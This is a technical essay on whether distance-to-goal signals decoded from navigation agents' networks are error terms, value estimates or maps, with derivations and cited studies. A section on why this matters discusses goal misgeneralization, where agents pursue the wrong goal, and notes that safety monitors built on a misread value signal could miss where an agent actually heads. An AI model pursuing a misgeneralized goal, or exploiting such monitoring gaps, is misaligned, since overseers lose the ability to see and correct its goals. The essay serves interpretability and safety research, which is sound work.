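# Distance to the goal in trained navigation agents: error signal or value estimate?

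## The question and the terms it needs

A navigation agent is a computer program that learns to move through an environment until it reaches a goal. Suppose an agent is in a small maze laid out as a grid of squares. The goal is three squares to its right, but a wall stands in between, and the shortest route around it takes seven steps. A researcher records the activity inside the neural network that makes the agent's decisions and passes it to a small statistical model that estimates the distance to the goal. The model outputs seven, then six after the agent takes a step along the route.

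At least two different mechanisms would produce that result. The network may work somewhat like a thermostat, holding a target (the goal square), comparing it with the agent's present square, and selecting the move that shrinks the gap. Seven is then the size of the gap. Or the network may have learned to predict the agent's score, which doesn't require comparing the agent's position with a target. Suppose the maze gives ten points for reaching the goal and deducts one point per step. An agent that takes the shortest route will collect three points from seven steps away and four from six. A network that predicts this score accurately contains a number that always equals ten minus the distance, so the researcher's model can recover the distance by subtracting that number from ten.

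### Terms from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the consequences of what it does. A *state* is the agent's situation, in enough detail to determine what can happen next. In the maze, it consists of the agent's square, the goal's square and the walls. An *action* is a move the agent can make, here up, down, left or right. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions or probabilities of actions. After each action, the environment returns a *reward*, a number that the task's designers choose, and training adjusts the network to increase the total reward. Objects other than the goal can also give rewards. In the mazes that Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) used for *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, an apple is worth one point, a strawberry two and the goal ten.

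Designers usually want early reward to count for more than late reward. *Discounting* does this by multiplying a reward by a *discount factor* γ, a number below 1, once for every step of delay. A reward delayed by k steps therefore counts as γ<sup>k</sup> of its original amount. With γ at 0.9, a point that arrives two steps late counts as 0.81. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, as Bista (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. As γ approaches 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present. A *step penalty* is another way to favour short routes. It gives the agent a small negative reward for every step it takes, like the one-point charge in the example.

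The *value* of a state is the total future reward, after any discounting, that the agent can expect from there if it keeps following its current policy. Value therefore depends on the policy as well as the state, so the same square is worth less to an agent that wanders than to one that goes straight to the goal. The agent cannot observe this value directly and has to learn a prediction of it, called the *value estimate* and written V.

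Value is assigned to a state, while the *advantage* of an action is how much better that action is than the agent's average from the same state. Suppose a half-trained agent averages one point from the square seven steps out. If a step up leads to an average of two and a half points, penalties included, its advantage is plus one and a half. If a step left leads to an average of zero, its advantage is minus one. An action that brings in reward can still have a negative advantage if the agent averages more from that state.

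Many agents divide the work between an *actor*, which chooses the actions, and a *critic*, which only predicts value. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) points out that researchers often call the critic "the value function", although strictly it is a neural network's approximation to that function. Bista describes the critic as "a learned measuring instrument". Training compares the actual result with the one the critic predicted, and makes the actor more likely to choose actions that did better than expected.

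The actor and critic can be two separate networks, but they often share most of their layers and split only near the output. The layers they share are called the *shared trunk*. The agents of Mirowski and colleagues are an extreme case, because the actor and critic share every intermediate layer and each has only one linear layer of its own on top. Training the critic therefore also changes the trunk that the actor depends on. A signal in the trunk could be there because it helped the critic, the actor, or both.

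### Terms from probing and control

The small model that output "seven" is a *probe*. To make one, researchers run the agent through many situations and record the network's activity and the true distance at each moment. They then fit a model that predicts the distance from the activity, and test it on held-out examples. The probe may be linear, which means it computes a weighted sum of the units' activity, or it may be a small neural network. The true distances come from outside the agent. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) probed a language model that navigated grid mazes, and they obtained the true distances from A*, a standard route-finding algorithm.

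The probe's location in the network also matters. *Lessons from reinforcement learning for biological representations of space* (2019) decoded the agent's position and orientation from the last layer before the network splits into policy and value. Both branches receive that layer's output, so a successful probe there doesn't show which branch the information serves. More generally, a successful probe shows that the activity contains enough information to work out a quantity, but not whether the network uses that information.

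The remaining vocabulary comes from control engineering. A thermostat has a *setpoint*, the temperature on the dial, and a sensor that measures the room's temperature. The *error term* is the difference between these two temperatures. With the dial at 20 degrees and the room at 17, the error is 3 and the heater runs. Once the room reaches 20, the error is zero and the heater stops. Because the correction depends on this difference, the heater would stay off in the same 17-degree room if the dial were set to 15.

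The word "error" can be confusing here because reinforcement learning uses it in a different sense. A *prediction error* is the gap between the critic's forecast and what then happened, and training uses it to improve the forecast. It does not directly measure distance to the goal, so an agent at the far end of a maze can have a prediction error of zero.

Distance also comes in two kinds: *straight-line distance*, which ignores obstacles, and *path distance*, the length of the shortest walkable route. For the agent behind the wall, the straight-line distance is three and the path distance is seven. The two can change in opposite directions. The agent's first step around the wall, upwards, cuts the path distance to six but slightly increases the straight-line distance. A probe study normally has to use path distance as its label because walls block the direct route, as *Contrastive Learning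 as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out for its own nine-room maze. Some designers also use path distance in training, by adding a *progress reward*, given at each step for the reduction in path distance to the goal.

### Three readings of a decoded distance

On the *error reading*, the decoded distance is an error term that the agent acts on. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour that depends on the difference between an object's present state and the final state that counts as its purpose. They gave a target-seeking torpedo as an example of a machine with a purpose built in. For the maze agent, this reading requires the network to encode the goal as a target, compute the gap from the agent's present position, and choose moves based on that gap. Reaching the goal does not show that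 the agent meets these requirements. Rosenblueth and colleagues also recognised purposeful behaviour without an error signal guiding it as it unfolds, such as the strike of a snake that gets no further signal from the frog once the movement has started.

On the *value reading*, what the probe decodes as distance is either the critic's value estimate, V, or features that the trunk acquired while the critic was learning V. A more distant reward is discounted more, and reaching it incurs a larger total step penalty, so a critic that predicts well will tend to rank squares in much the same order as distance does. Arghal and colleagues note that in their mazes the value of a state under the best possible policy is a monotonic function of its distance from the goal. In either case, the signal exists because it helps to predict reward, and it could do so accurately without affecting the agent's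 choice of moves.

On the *map reading*, the network may encode the positions of the agent and the goal without computing the distance between them. The distance follows from those positions and the layout of the maze, so a flexible enough probe can learn to calculate it, and the calculation then happens in the probe. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points out that in mazes generally, the goal state determines the goal's position, so any representation that preserves the goal's identity contains everything needed to recover distance. An agent could use such a map to recognise a dead end, for example, with no distance signal anywhere in the network.

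More than one reading can be true of the same network. A trunk that encodes both positions fits the map reading. A critic on top of it may turn those positions into a value estimate, while the actor, through other units in the same layers, compares them and acts on the difference. A probe fitted to a whole layer would use whatever information improved its predictions. The distinction between error and value is also less sharp in an agent that chooses moves by comparing the value estimates of neighbouring squares, because those estimates guide its moves. The main question for any particular network is therefore which signals its choice of action depends on, and how strongly.

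### Why the difference matters

The question matters in practice because researchers are trying to find goals inside networks. An agent's good behaviour in training does not settle what it pursues. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) use "goal misgeneralization" to mean that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. If a maze always has its cheese in the top right corner during training, going to the cheese and going to the corner earn the same reward. The difference shows only when somebody moves the cheese. Pursuing the wrong goal is harmless in a toy maze but could do harm in a system with real responsibilities.

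Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied such a network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They reasoned that people who understand a system's goals can better predict its behaviour in unfamiliar settings, so they searched the network for activity that marks the location of the cheese, then edited that activity to try to send the agent elsewhere. Arghal and colleagues worry about testing by behaviour alone, because a system with the wrong goals may behave well whenever good behaviour serves those goals. They think there is no established method yet for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

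Finding a genuine error term would be valuable for this work because an error is a distance to a particular target. A researcher could then ask whether that target was the cheese or the corner. This would be like reading the setting on the thermostat's dial, and changing the setting should change where the agent goes.

A value estimate offers no such guarantee, because it predicts reward and may respond to features of the maze that don't influence the actor. This is possible in the network that Mirowski and colleagues used, where the layer that outputs V sits on its own branch, so removing it after training would not change the agent's actions. Langosco and colleagues treat an agent's actor and critic as separate learners because the two can learn different proxies for the intended goal. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents and coined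 the term "value-policy dissociation" for cases in which a probe can identify the better action but the agent takes a worse one.

Someone who mistook a value estimate for an error term could therefore name the wrong goal. They would take the goal to be the place where the critic predicts the most reward, and any safety monitor they built on that assumption would track the critic's predictions even if the agent headed somewhere else. Mistaking a map for an error term leads to a different problem. The network does represent the goal's location, but it quite possibly represents the locations of other objects in the maze too, so the map alone does not show which object the agent pursues.

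As the agent approaches the goal in an ordinary run, the gap closes and the expected reward rises at the same time, so more recordings of such runs will not help much to separate the two. Separating them takes a *dissociation*, a manipulation that changes one of two usually linked quantities and leaves the other fixed. For instance, an experimenter might double the reward at the goal without moving the goal. Timing can also help, because a critic's estimate is often a *cached value*, learned from past experience and unchanged until new experience corrects it.

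## Why a value estimate falls with distance, and when it does not

The exact relation between value and distance depends on the rewards and discount factor that the designers choose. It is easiest to derive for an agent that always takes the shortest route, whose moves always succeed, and whose only positive reward is R, received at the goal. Let d be the number of steps left. The reward arrives after the last step, so it is discounted over d steps, and an agent on the goal square has a value of R. A step penalty applies when the agent takes the step, so the first penalty is undiscounted. Starting the discounting one step later would slightly rescale the curves of value against distance without changing their shape.

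### Discounting, step penalties, or both

With discounting and no step penalty, the value is

V = R·γ<sup>d</sup>

At γ = 0.9, each extra step therefore removes a tenth of whatever value is left. Solving for d recovers the distance:

d = log(V/R) / log γ

*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) defines the distance to a goal this way, with R = 1. It treats learning the value and learning the distance as the same problem if each action has only one possible result.

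With a step penalty c and no discounting, the agent pays c for each remaining step and collects R at the end:

V = R − c·d, so d = (R − V)/c

The opening example used this formula with R = 10 and c = 1. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) describes a critic that has this linear relation by design. The critic's value runs from 0 at the goal to −1 at roughly the longest distance the task allows, and multiplying its magnitude by that distance gives the predicted number of steps.

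Many agents face both a discount and a penalty. Later penalties then shrink along with the reward, and d of them add up to c(1 + γ + … + γ<sup>d−1</sup>), which equals c(1 − γ<sup>d</sup>)/(1 − γ). *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) uses this sum, with c = 1, as the cost of a stretch of steps. The value becomes

V = R·γ<sup>d</sup> − c(1 − γ<sup>d</sup>)/(1 − γ)

It helps to write F for c/(1 − γ), the discounted total that an agent would pay if it walked forever. Then

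V = (R + F)·γ<sup>d</sup> − F, so d = log((V + F)/(R + F)) / log γ

The curve is still exponential, but far from the goal it levels off at −F instead of zero.

Opryshko, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, used this last formula, with R = 0 and c = 1, to convert trained agents' value estimates into numbers of steps. They used these as edge lengths in a graph of states from the training data, and a standard route-finding algorithm then picked intermediate targets for the unchanged agent. In a giant maze with a simulated walking robot, this raised one agent's success rate from 1.4% to 78.6%. Planning with straight-line distances instead gave 60.2%. The value estimates evidently contained usable information about path distance that the agent had not been exploiting.

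A critic can learn any of these curves without measuring a distance. *Navigating through Temporal Difference* (Dayan, 1990) describes an agent that moves at random on a grid with a barrier and doesn't know where the goal is. It loses one point for every move except a move onto the goal. The learning rule only adjusts the prediction for each square towards one point less than the average prediction for the squares one move away. Repeated corrections spread information outward from the goal. Dayan concluded that the predictions end up monotonically related to the number of steps from the goal, so a rise in the prediction after a move is a sign that the move helped.

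However, the agent learns the average length of its own random walk to the goal, which may not rank squares exactly as the shortest path does. For example, a square beside the goal that also opens onto a large room can have a longer average walk than a square two steps from the goal in a short dead end.

In 2016, Mirowski and colleagues published an early plot of the same effect in a deep network. They recorded the value estimate through whole episodes in two 3D mazes and marked each arrival at the goal. The estimate rose as the agent approached the goal.

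### How precisely value gives distance

The inverse formulas return the exact distance if V is exact. A trained critic makes errors, and the same error shifts the recovered distance more where the curve is nearly flat. Under discounting, an error of e in the value shifts the recovered distance by about e/(R·γ<sup>d</sup>·|ln γ|) steps. Under a pure step penalty, the shift is e/c steps at any distance. The table uses R = 1 and a critic error of 0.01.

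| Steps to goal | Value with γ = 0.9 and no penalty | Resulting blur in steps | Value with a penalty of 0.01 and no discount | Resulting blur in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 18 | 0.50 | 1 |

The figure of 18 comes from the slope of the curve at 50 steps, and it understates the problem. The value there is only 0.005, so an error of 0.01 is about twice as large as the value itself. With a critic that is 0.01 too high, the formula returns about 40 steps, while an estimate that is 0.01 too low is negative and corresponds to no distance. Opryshko and colleagues clip their agents' estimates to the valid range before converting them, because otherwise some distances would be infinite.

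Adding a penalty to a discounted task barely helps. With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and c = 0.01, the penalty makes the slope only 1.1 times as steep, and the blur at 50 steps is still about 17 steps.

This makes the value reading testable. If a decoded distance comes from a discounted value, and the critic's errors are about the same size everywhere, the error in the decoded distance should grow by a factor of 1/γ with every step away from the goal. Between 5 and 50 steps, it should grow about 115 times larger at γ = 0.9 but only 1.6 times larger at γ = 0.99, so the test needs routes that are long compared with 1/(1 − γ) steps. Comparing two agents that differ only in γ would make the test more convincing, because the agent with the lower γ should lose precision closer to the goal. For an agent with a step penalty and no discount, the same reasoning predicts equal precision at every distance.

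In real critics, the size of the error varies from state to state. *HIQL* (2023), which introduced a two-level method for reaching distant goals, reported that the noise in a learned value generally grew with the true distance to the goal in a set of generated mazes. Part of the reason, as Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues explain in *GTRL* (2026), is that information about a goal travels one step per update. The value estimate for a state T steps away therefore depends on about T successive updates, each inheriting the error of the one before. Jeon and Lee point to another problem, which is that an update that uses the highest of several noisy value estimates tends to pick one that is too high and pass that error on.

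In *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared the HIQL critic's estimate with the ideal value at each point along near-optimal routes of 250 to 2,000 steps. They converted both into steps to the goal because the ideal curve is so flat far from it. The two matched closely near the goal. Beyond a certain distance, the learned value often failed to rise as the agent moved forward, so it no longer ranked the states correctly.

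Opryshko and colleagues found a similar split between short and long range when they checked whether the converted distances were consistent with one another. A trip from A to C should never be longer than a trip from A to C through B. For two of the three methods they checked, at most 5.6% of state triples drawn from the whole maze broke this rule, but the average violation was around 580 steps. Among states that the critic estimated to be close together, violations were more common (8% to 13%) but averaged only one to three steps. The third method had almost no violations, because it learns a distance with the rule built in.

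Raising γ makes the value decay more slowly, so distance is easier to recover from it at long range. At γ = 0.99 and a distance of 50 steps, an error of 0.01 in the value shifts the distance estimate by only about 1.6 steps. But a higher γ also makes the value harder to learn. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reported that ordinary value networks rapidly lost the correct order of states as γ rose, in some cases approaching a random order.

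A distance signal that gets worse far from the goal is only weak evidence that the signal is a value estimate. A critic with a pure step penalty could show the same decline through accumulated learning errors, and so could a map that is less accurate for places the agent rarely visits. It would be more informative if a probe stayed accurate to within a step at distances where the discounted value is almost zero, because the probe would have to be using something other than V.

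### Rewards that flatten or reverse the slope

With no discount and no step penalty, the formulas reduce to V = R at every distance. An agent that reaches the goal after five steps earns as much as one that takes five thousand, so the value depends only on whether the agent will arrive. A distance decoded from such an agent cannot come from an accurate V. A γ very close to 1 gives nearly the same result on short routes. At γ = 0.999, the value 50 steps out is 95% of the value at the goal.

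Progress rewards, which are not rare, can make the value estimate rise with distance instead of fall. *DD-PPO* (Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) trained simulated robots to reach given coordinates inside scanned buildings. At each step the robot could move forward 0.25 m, turn by 10 degrees or stop. It earned one point for each metre it cut from the path distance to the goal and lost 0.01 points for every step. At the end it received up to 2.5 points, and γ was 0.99. *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (Janny, Poirier and colleagues, 2025) used a similar scheme, with 2.5 points for success, the same step penalty and a further 0.1 off for a collision. On the real robot in that study, the critic's estimate settled at 2.5 on arrival.

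Take a robot from the first of these studies that faces straight down a clear route to the goal. Each forward step earns 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24 points. If n steps remain, the value is the discounted sum of those payments plus the discounted final reward:

V = 0.24·(1 − 0.99<sup>n</sup>)/(1 − 0.99) + 2.5·0.99<sup>n</sup> = 24 − 21.5·0.99<sup>n</sup>

At the goal, n is 0 and the value is 2.5. One metre away, n is 4 and the value is about 3.3. Ten metres away, n is 40 and the value is about 9.6. On very long routes, the value approaches 24. It rises with distance because a robot further away has more progress rewards left to collect.

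In general, if each forward step earns a reward of p after the penalty, the value rises with distance when p/(1 − γ) is greater than the final reward and falls when it is smaller. Here p/(1 − γ) is 24, so a final reward of 24 would make the value flat, and a larger one would make it fall with distance, as usual.

The reversed curve still gives the distance, through n = log((24 − V)/21.5)/log 0.99. Within ten metres of the goal, an error of 0.01 in the value changes the distance estimate by less than 2 cm. A linear probe can use a rising signal as easily as a falling one, so its accuracy would not reveal the reversal. But someone who assumed that a high value means "close to the goal" would mistake far positions for near ones.

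In this task, value also depends on two things besides distance: the robot's heading and the route it has already taken. Each turning step subtracts 0.01 from the reward and brings the robot no closer to the goal. A robot ten metres from the goal that must first turn through 90 degrees needs nine extra steps, which lower its value from 9.6 to 8.7. The formula would then put the goal about 8.5 m away, although the path distance has not changed. The route matters because Wijmans and colleagues multiply the final reward of 2.5 points by the ratio of the shortest path length to the length the robot travelled. A robot that has travelled twice the necessary distance receives 1.25 points. Two robots in the same spot with the same goal can therefore have different values.

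### Slips, wrong turns, time limits and hidden goals

All of these formulas assume that an agent d steps from the goal arrives after exactly d steps. If the length of the trip can vary, the value under discounting depends on the whole range of possible trips. Writing T for the number of steps the agent actually takes, the value is

V = R × the average of γ<sup>T</sup>

with γ<sup>T</sup> counted as zero if the agent never arrives. Chowdhury and colleagues give an intuitive equivalent for R = 1. If the episode had a chance of 1 − γ of ending at every step, V would be the probability of reaching the goal before that happened.

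A teleporter illustrates the effect of chance. One step takes the agent, with equal probability, either to a square next to the goal, for a trip of two steps in all, or to the far end of a corridor, for a trip of eleven. At γ = 0.99 the value is 0.938, which converts to 6.4 steps. This is close to the average trip of 6.5 steps and well above the shortest possible trip of two. At γ = 0.9 the value converts to about 5.5 steps, because heavier discounting gives more weight to the shorter trip. An undiscounted step penalty has no such bias, and its value would convert to exactly 6.5 steps.

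Slips that are equally likely everywhere do much less harm. Suppose one move in five fails and leaves the agent where it was. At γ = 0.9, the value then falls by a factor of 0.878 per square instead of 0.9. The decline is still exponential, but each square counts as about 1.23 steps, a conversion that a probe would easily learn. Slips that occur only in some parts of the maze are more useful to an experimenter, because they lower the value there without changing the path distance.

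An imperfect policy has a similar effect. Suppose an agent is four steps from the goal but takes a wrong turn half the time and then needs thirty steps. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, its value is the average of 0.656 and 0.042, or 0.349. A square ten steps from the goal has the same value if the agent never goes wrong from there. An accurate critic will therefore give the two squares the same estimate, even though one is less than half as far from the goal. This matters most early in training, when mistakes are common, and in parts of the maze that the agent has rarely visited.

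If the agent never reaches the goal, the value contains no information about distance. With discounting and no penalty per move, the value is zero. Dayan noted that if the experimenter removes the goal but still subtracts a point for each move, the predictions fall towards minus infinity. With discounting, they would fall only to −F.

A time limit leaves the value unchanged until too few steps remain to reach the goal, and then the value drops abruptly. Without a penalty, an agent that needs 20 steps has a value of zero once only 19 remain. A critic that cannot observe the time remaining can only learn an average over these cases. If the agent has even odds of arriving in time, the critic's estimate is half of what distance alone would give. At γ = 0.9, converting that estimate back to a distance would give about 26.6 steps instead of 20.

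The mazes of Mirowski and colleagues combine several of these complications. When the agent reaches the goal, it moves to a new starting point and can return for another ten points, until the episode ends after a fixed time. The value on the goal square is therefore R plus W, where W is the value of the fresh start, and the value at distance d is (R + W)·γ<sup>d</sup>. Converting this value to a distance with R alone would place the agent too close to the goal, and would give a negative distance right beside it. W also shrinks as the episode runs out, so the right conversion changes over time.

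The apples and strawberries in these mazes also give rewards, so the value can fall as the agent gets closer to the goal. Suppose a strawberry worth two points is one step ahead and the goal is 21 steps away, and ignore the rewards that follow the goal. At γ = 0.9 the value is 2.9. After the agent eats the strawberry, the value drops to 1.2, although the goal is now a step closer. Mirowski and colleagues plotted the value for two agents, one of which had trained with clipped rewards, which made an apple count as much as the goal. A peak in that agent's value could mark either an apple or the goal.

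The agent's observations also limit the critic's accuracy. Suppose two corridors look identical, but one is 5 steps from the goal and the other is 20, and the agent visits them equally often. A critic without memory has to give both the same estimate. At γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the best single estimate is 0.356, which corresponds to a distance of 9.8 steps, too far for the first corridor and too near for the second.

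Memory can resolve such cases only after the agent has learned where the goal is. In both mazes in the value plots, the goal was in a new place each episode, and in one maze it was hidden in an alcove. On its first search, the agent could pass within a few steps of that alcove without any reason for its value estimate to rise. After it has found the goal once, its estimate at the same square can be much higher, although the path distance is the same.

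## What a controller's error term does that a value estimate does not

The value formulas include the distance to the goal but not its direction. In a straight corridor, V is the same seven steps to the left of the goal as seven steps to the right, although the agent has to move in opposite directions. When a controller regulates a single number, the sign of its error gives the direction of the correction.

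### The simplest feedback controller

Suppose the state is a position s on a line, and an action u changes it to s + u. The error e is the position minus the target. (The thermostat example used the opposite order, which only flips the signs.) Each step adds a penalty of e² for being off target and u² for the effort of moving, and the controller should minimize the total penalty over an unlimited number of steps.

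Doubling the starting error doubles every later error and correction, which quadruples the cost. The lowest possible cost must therefore be K·e² for some number K. A correction of u costs e² + u² now and leaves an error of e + u, which will cost another K(e + u)². The sum

e² + u² + K(e + u)²

is smallest at u = −K·e/(1 + K). With that correction, the sum has to equal K·e² again, and this condition simplifies to K² = K + 1. The positive solution is about 1.618, the golden ratio, so

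u = −0.618·e, and the cost still to come is 1.618·e²

The controller starts with an error of 3 and moves by −1.85, which leaves an error of 1.15. The next two moves reduce the error to 0.44 and then 0.17. The total cost is 14.56, compared with 18 for removing the whole error in one move.

*A Simple Optimal Control Sequence in Terms of Fibonacci Numbers* (McCausland, 1972) solves the same problem for a limited number of steps. If the final position is free, the last correction is zero, because there is no later error to reduce. The controller should remove 1/2 of the error with two steps left, 3/5 with three, and 8/13 (0.615) with four. These fractions are ratios of neighbouring Fibonacci numbers, and they approach 0.618 as the number of remaining steps grows.

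An error of −3 also costs 14.56, but the best correction is +1.85. The two situations have the same value but need opposite actions. On a plane with the same costs in both directions, all positions on a circle around the goal have the same value, but each needs a different move.

Value is a function of the error here (V = −1.618·e²), so anyone who can decode e from a network can also compute V. A close match between a decoded signal and V therefore doesn't count against the error interpretation. But V doesn't give the sign of the error, since a value of −14.56 could come from an error of 3 or −3. A linear probe for distance can also miss a signed error. If the recorded situations lie evenly on both sides of the target, e has no linear correlation with its own size, so the probe could fail on a unit that encodes e perfectly and do well on a unit that encodes V.

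The cost and the correction also depend differently on the weights given to error and effort. *Using Generalized Fibonacci Sequences for Solving the One-Dimensional LQR Problem* (Byström, Lystad and Nyman, 2010) treats the case in which these weights can be any positive numbers. The fraction of the error that the controller removes depends on the ratio of the two weights, while the cost still to come grows with their overall size. Doubling both weights therefore doubles the cost and leaves every correction unchanged. Quadrupling only the weight on error raises the corrected fraction from 0.618 to 0.828, even though the error itself is still 3.

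A controller tracking a moving target may still act when its error is zero. In *LQ tracking (LQT) via dynamic programming*, the control law is a planned action minus a multiple of the difference between the present state and the reference state, so when the two states match, the planned action remains.

### Enough information for value, too little for action

In *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of the +3 and −3 problem for agents that can pursue many goals. Such agents often work from a compressed code for the goal. In HIQL, a high-level policy picks an intermediate target a few steps ahead and passes it, as a code, to a low-level policy that makes the moves. HIQL trains this code through its critic. This assumes that a code good enough for predicting value is also good enough for choosing actions.

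In their counterexample, an agent moves along the whole numbers by +1 or −1 and loses a point per step until it reaches its goal g. The best possible value depends only on the distance |s − g| between the agent's position s and the goal, so a critic can compute it exactly from either the signed difference s − g or the distance alone. But an agent at 5 has to step right if the goal is 6 and left if the goal is 4, and the distance is 1 in both cases. A policy that receives only its own position and the distance can't determine which way to step.

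The general result uses *conditional mutual information*, I(X; Y | W), which is the average amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X when W is already known. Let S be the state, G the goal, V the best possible value, A the best action and Z the code. The code is *value-sufficient* if I(V; G | S, Z) = 0, meaning that seeing the full goal would not improve a prediction of value made from the state and the code. It is *action-sufficient* if the same holds for predicting the best action, so that I(A; G | S, Z) = 0. If I(A; G | S, Z) is above zero, no policy that works from the code can match the best policy, however much data it trains on.

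Value sufficiency does not imply action sufficiency because goals with equal value can lie in different directions. For any value-sufficient code,

I(A; G | S, Z) = I(A; G | S, V) − I(A; Z | S, V)

The left side is the information about the best action that the code lacks. I(A; G | S, V) is the information missing when only the state and the value are known, and I(A; Z | S, V) is how much of that the code supplies. This contribution can be zero even when the code predicts value accurately. On the number line, if the goal is equally likely to be one step to the left or one step to the right, the value leaves one bit missing, which the signed difference supplies and the distance does not.

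Hyeon and colleagues then measured both gaps exactly in a small world, a 4 × 4 grid where an agent picks up one of two cubes and puts it down on a chosen square. They calculated the shortest solution for every combination of state and goal, so no learning error could blur the result. Four of their codes mark out the range:

| What the code keeps | Missing information about value | Missing information about the best action |
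|---|---|---|
| Signed displacements, agent to cube and cube to destination | 0 | 0 |
| Only the signs of those displacements | 0.99 | 0.0003 |
| Only the two distances | 0 | 0.08 |
| Only the value | 0 | 0.23 |

Unlike the distance code, the codes with displacements or signs also record which cube to move, so the loss of direction may not explain all of the 0.08. The sign code discards nearly all information about distance but still almost determines the best move. Across 2,000 random codes, task success followed the action gap much more closely than the value gap.

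The same change made simulated robot arms succeed much more often. Hyeon and colleagues took a HIQL-type agent and replaced the code from the critic with one trained together with the low-level policy. On data from near-optimal demonstrations, success rose from 26% to 42% with two cubes, from 16% to 41% with three and from 1% to 28% with four. On noisier data the gains were smaller, for example from 9% to 19% with three cubes. On a cube task with camera images as input, success rose from 5% to 53%.

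The critic's value estimates rose reliably along the best routes, so a poor critic does not explain the low scores. Badly chosen intermediate targets do not explain them either, because the low-level policy with the critic's code did much worse even when a perfect planner supplied the targets. Lost information is only part of the explanation, since an agent given the raw target, which loses nothing, scored only 23% with three cubes. A code also has to be simple enough for the high-level policy to predict, and that simplicity may account for some of the improvement.

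The failure also requires a code that mixes the goal with the agent's position. Suppose a code depends on the goal alone and predicts the value exactly from every state. If two different goals shared a code, they would have the same value at every state. But at either goal's location, the value is zero only for that goal, so no two goals can share a code. A navigation network layer that encodes the goal separately therefore has to keep the goal's identity to support an exact critic, much as the map reading supposes. A later layer, where goal and position have merged, can keep the distance and drop the direction. A distance signal is more ambiguous in the later layer because distance could be the only information about the goal that is left.

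### What the size of a distance could control

The actor can choose which way to go from direction alone, so it depends on the size of a distance signal only if it uses size for something else. The controller above uses size to set the length of the move. The thermostat doesn't need size even for that, since a simple heater with the dial at 20 runs at the same power in a 17-degree room as in a 12-degree one.

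The size of the error matters a great deal for a machine with momentum. A vehicle that brakes at 1 m/s² needs two metres to stop from 2 m/s and eight metres from 4 m/s, so it has to compare the remaining distance with its speed well before it arrives. Scale can also matter along the way. *MetricNet* (Nayak, Makowski and colleagues, 2025) deals with robot policies that generate a path as a string of waypoints with no fixed scale, so the path gives the shape of the route but not its length in metres. The usual controllers discard most of such a path and head straight for a single waypoint, which can take the robot towards an obstacle that the full path would have avoided. Nayak and colleagues added a network that predicts the real distance from one waypoint to the next, though not the distance to the final goal, and this significantly improved navigation in simulation.

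An agent can also use the distance to decide when to stop. Wijmans and colleagues' agents have a separate stop action, and an agent that stops too soon fails, however well it has steered. To make this decision, the agent needs to know whether the distance is nearly zero, and the difference between 30 and 40 steps doesn't matter.

Distance can also influence a choice between goals, but only in combination with reward. If an agent loses one point per step and the episode ends at the first goal it reaches, a ten-point goal seven steps away earns three points and a six-point goal two steps away earns four. If the penalty is half a point, the same goals at the same distances earn 6.5 and 5, so the ten-point goal becomes the better choice. An agent that weighs goals against each other needs something like their values, so a distance signal that affects which goal it picks would fit the value reading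 at least as well as the error reading.

The maze agent therefore has little use for the exact distance to the goal. It moves one square per step whether the goal is seven squares away or seventy, and if it stops automatically on the goal square, it doesn't need the distance to know when to stop. The sign code supports this conclusion, since it lost almost nothing needed to choose the best action. If a probe finds a finely graded distance in such an agent, training the actor is an unlikely explanation, whereas the critic can use that distance to estimate value.

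### Agents that move towards higher value

A serious objection to separating the two signals like this is that a value estimate could also serve as an error term. An agent could estimate the value of each neighbouring state and move to the best one, and in a maze with one goal, raising V means getting closer to the goal. The calculation for the one-number controller also finds the correction this way, by comparing the total costs of all possible values of u. A machine would move identically whether it repeated that comparison at every step or stored the rule u = −0.618·e.

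The objection is correct that value can steer an agent, but the steering comes from differences in value between the agent's options, whereas a distance probe normally recovers the value of the present state.

Suppose the maze agent is seven steps from its goal, earns ten points for reaching it, and loses one point per step. Stepping up brings it to a square six steps away, which is worth 4 points, so the move is worth −1 + 4 = 3 points. Stepping back brings it to a square eight steps away, which is worth 2 points, so that move is worth −1 + 2 = 1 point. The agent should therefore step up. Adding 100 to both totals makes them 103 and 101, and stepping up is still better by two points. The added constant can differ between states without changing any choice, as long as it is the same for every action within a state.

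Adding the same constant to every action's value also doesn't change the behaviour of an agent that chooses at random but favours better actions. Such an agent commonly picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. The constant multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalised. Advantages don't change either, because the constant raises both the action's value and the average it is measured against.

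An experimenter could therefore raise every option's value by three points, as though the goal had moved three steps closer, without changing the agent's move. Raising the value of just one wrong option by three points would send the agent the wrong way. An agent that steers by value relies on the slope of its value estimate, which gives the direction to move.

Discounting shrinks the difference in value between neighbouring squares as distance from the goal grows. At γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the squares six and eight steps from the goal differ in value by 0.10, while those 49 and 51 steps away differ by only 0.001. A critic with errors of 0.01 could guide the agent reliably near the goal, but the agent's choice would be close to chance 50 steps away.

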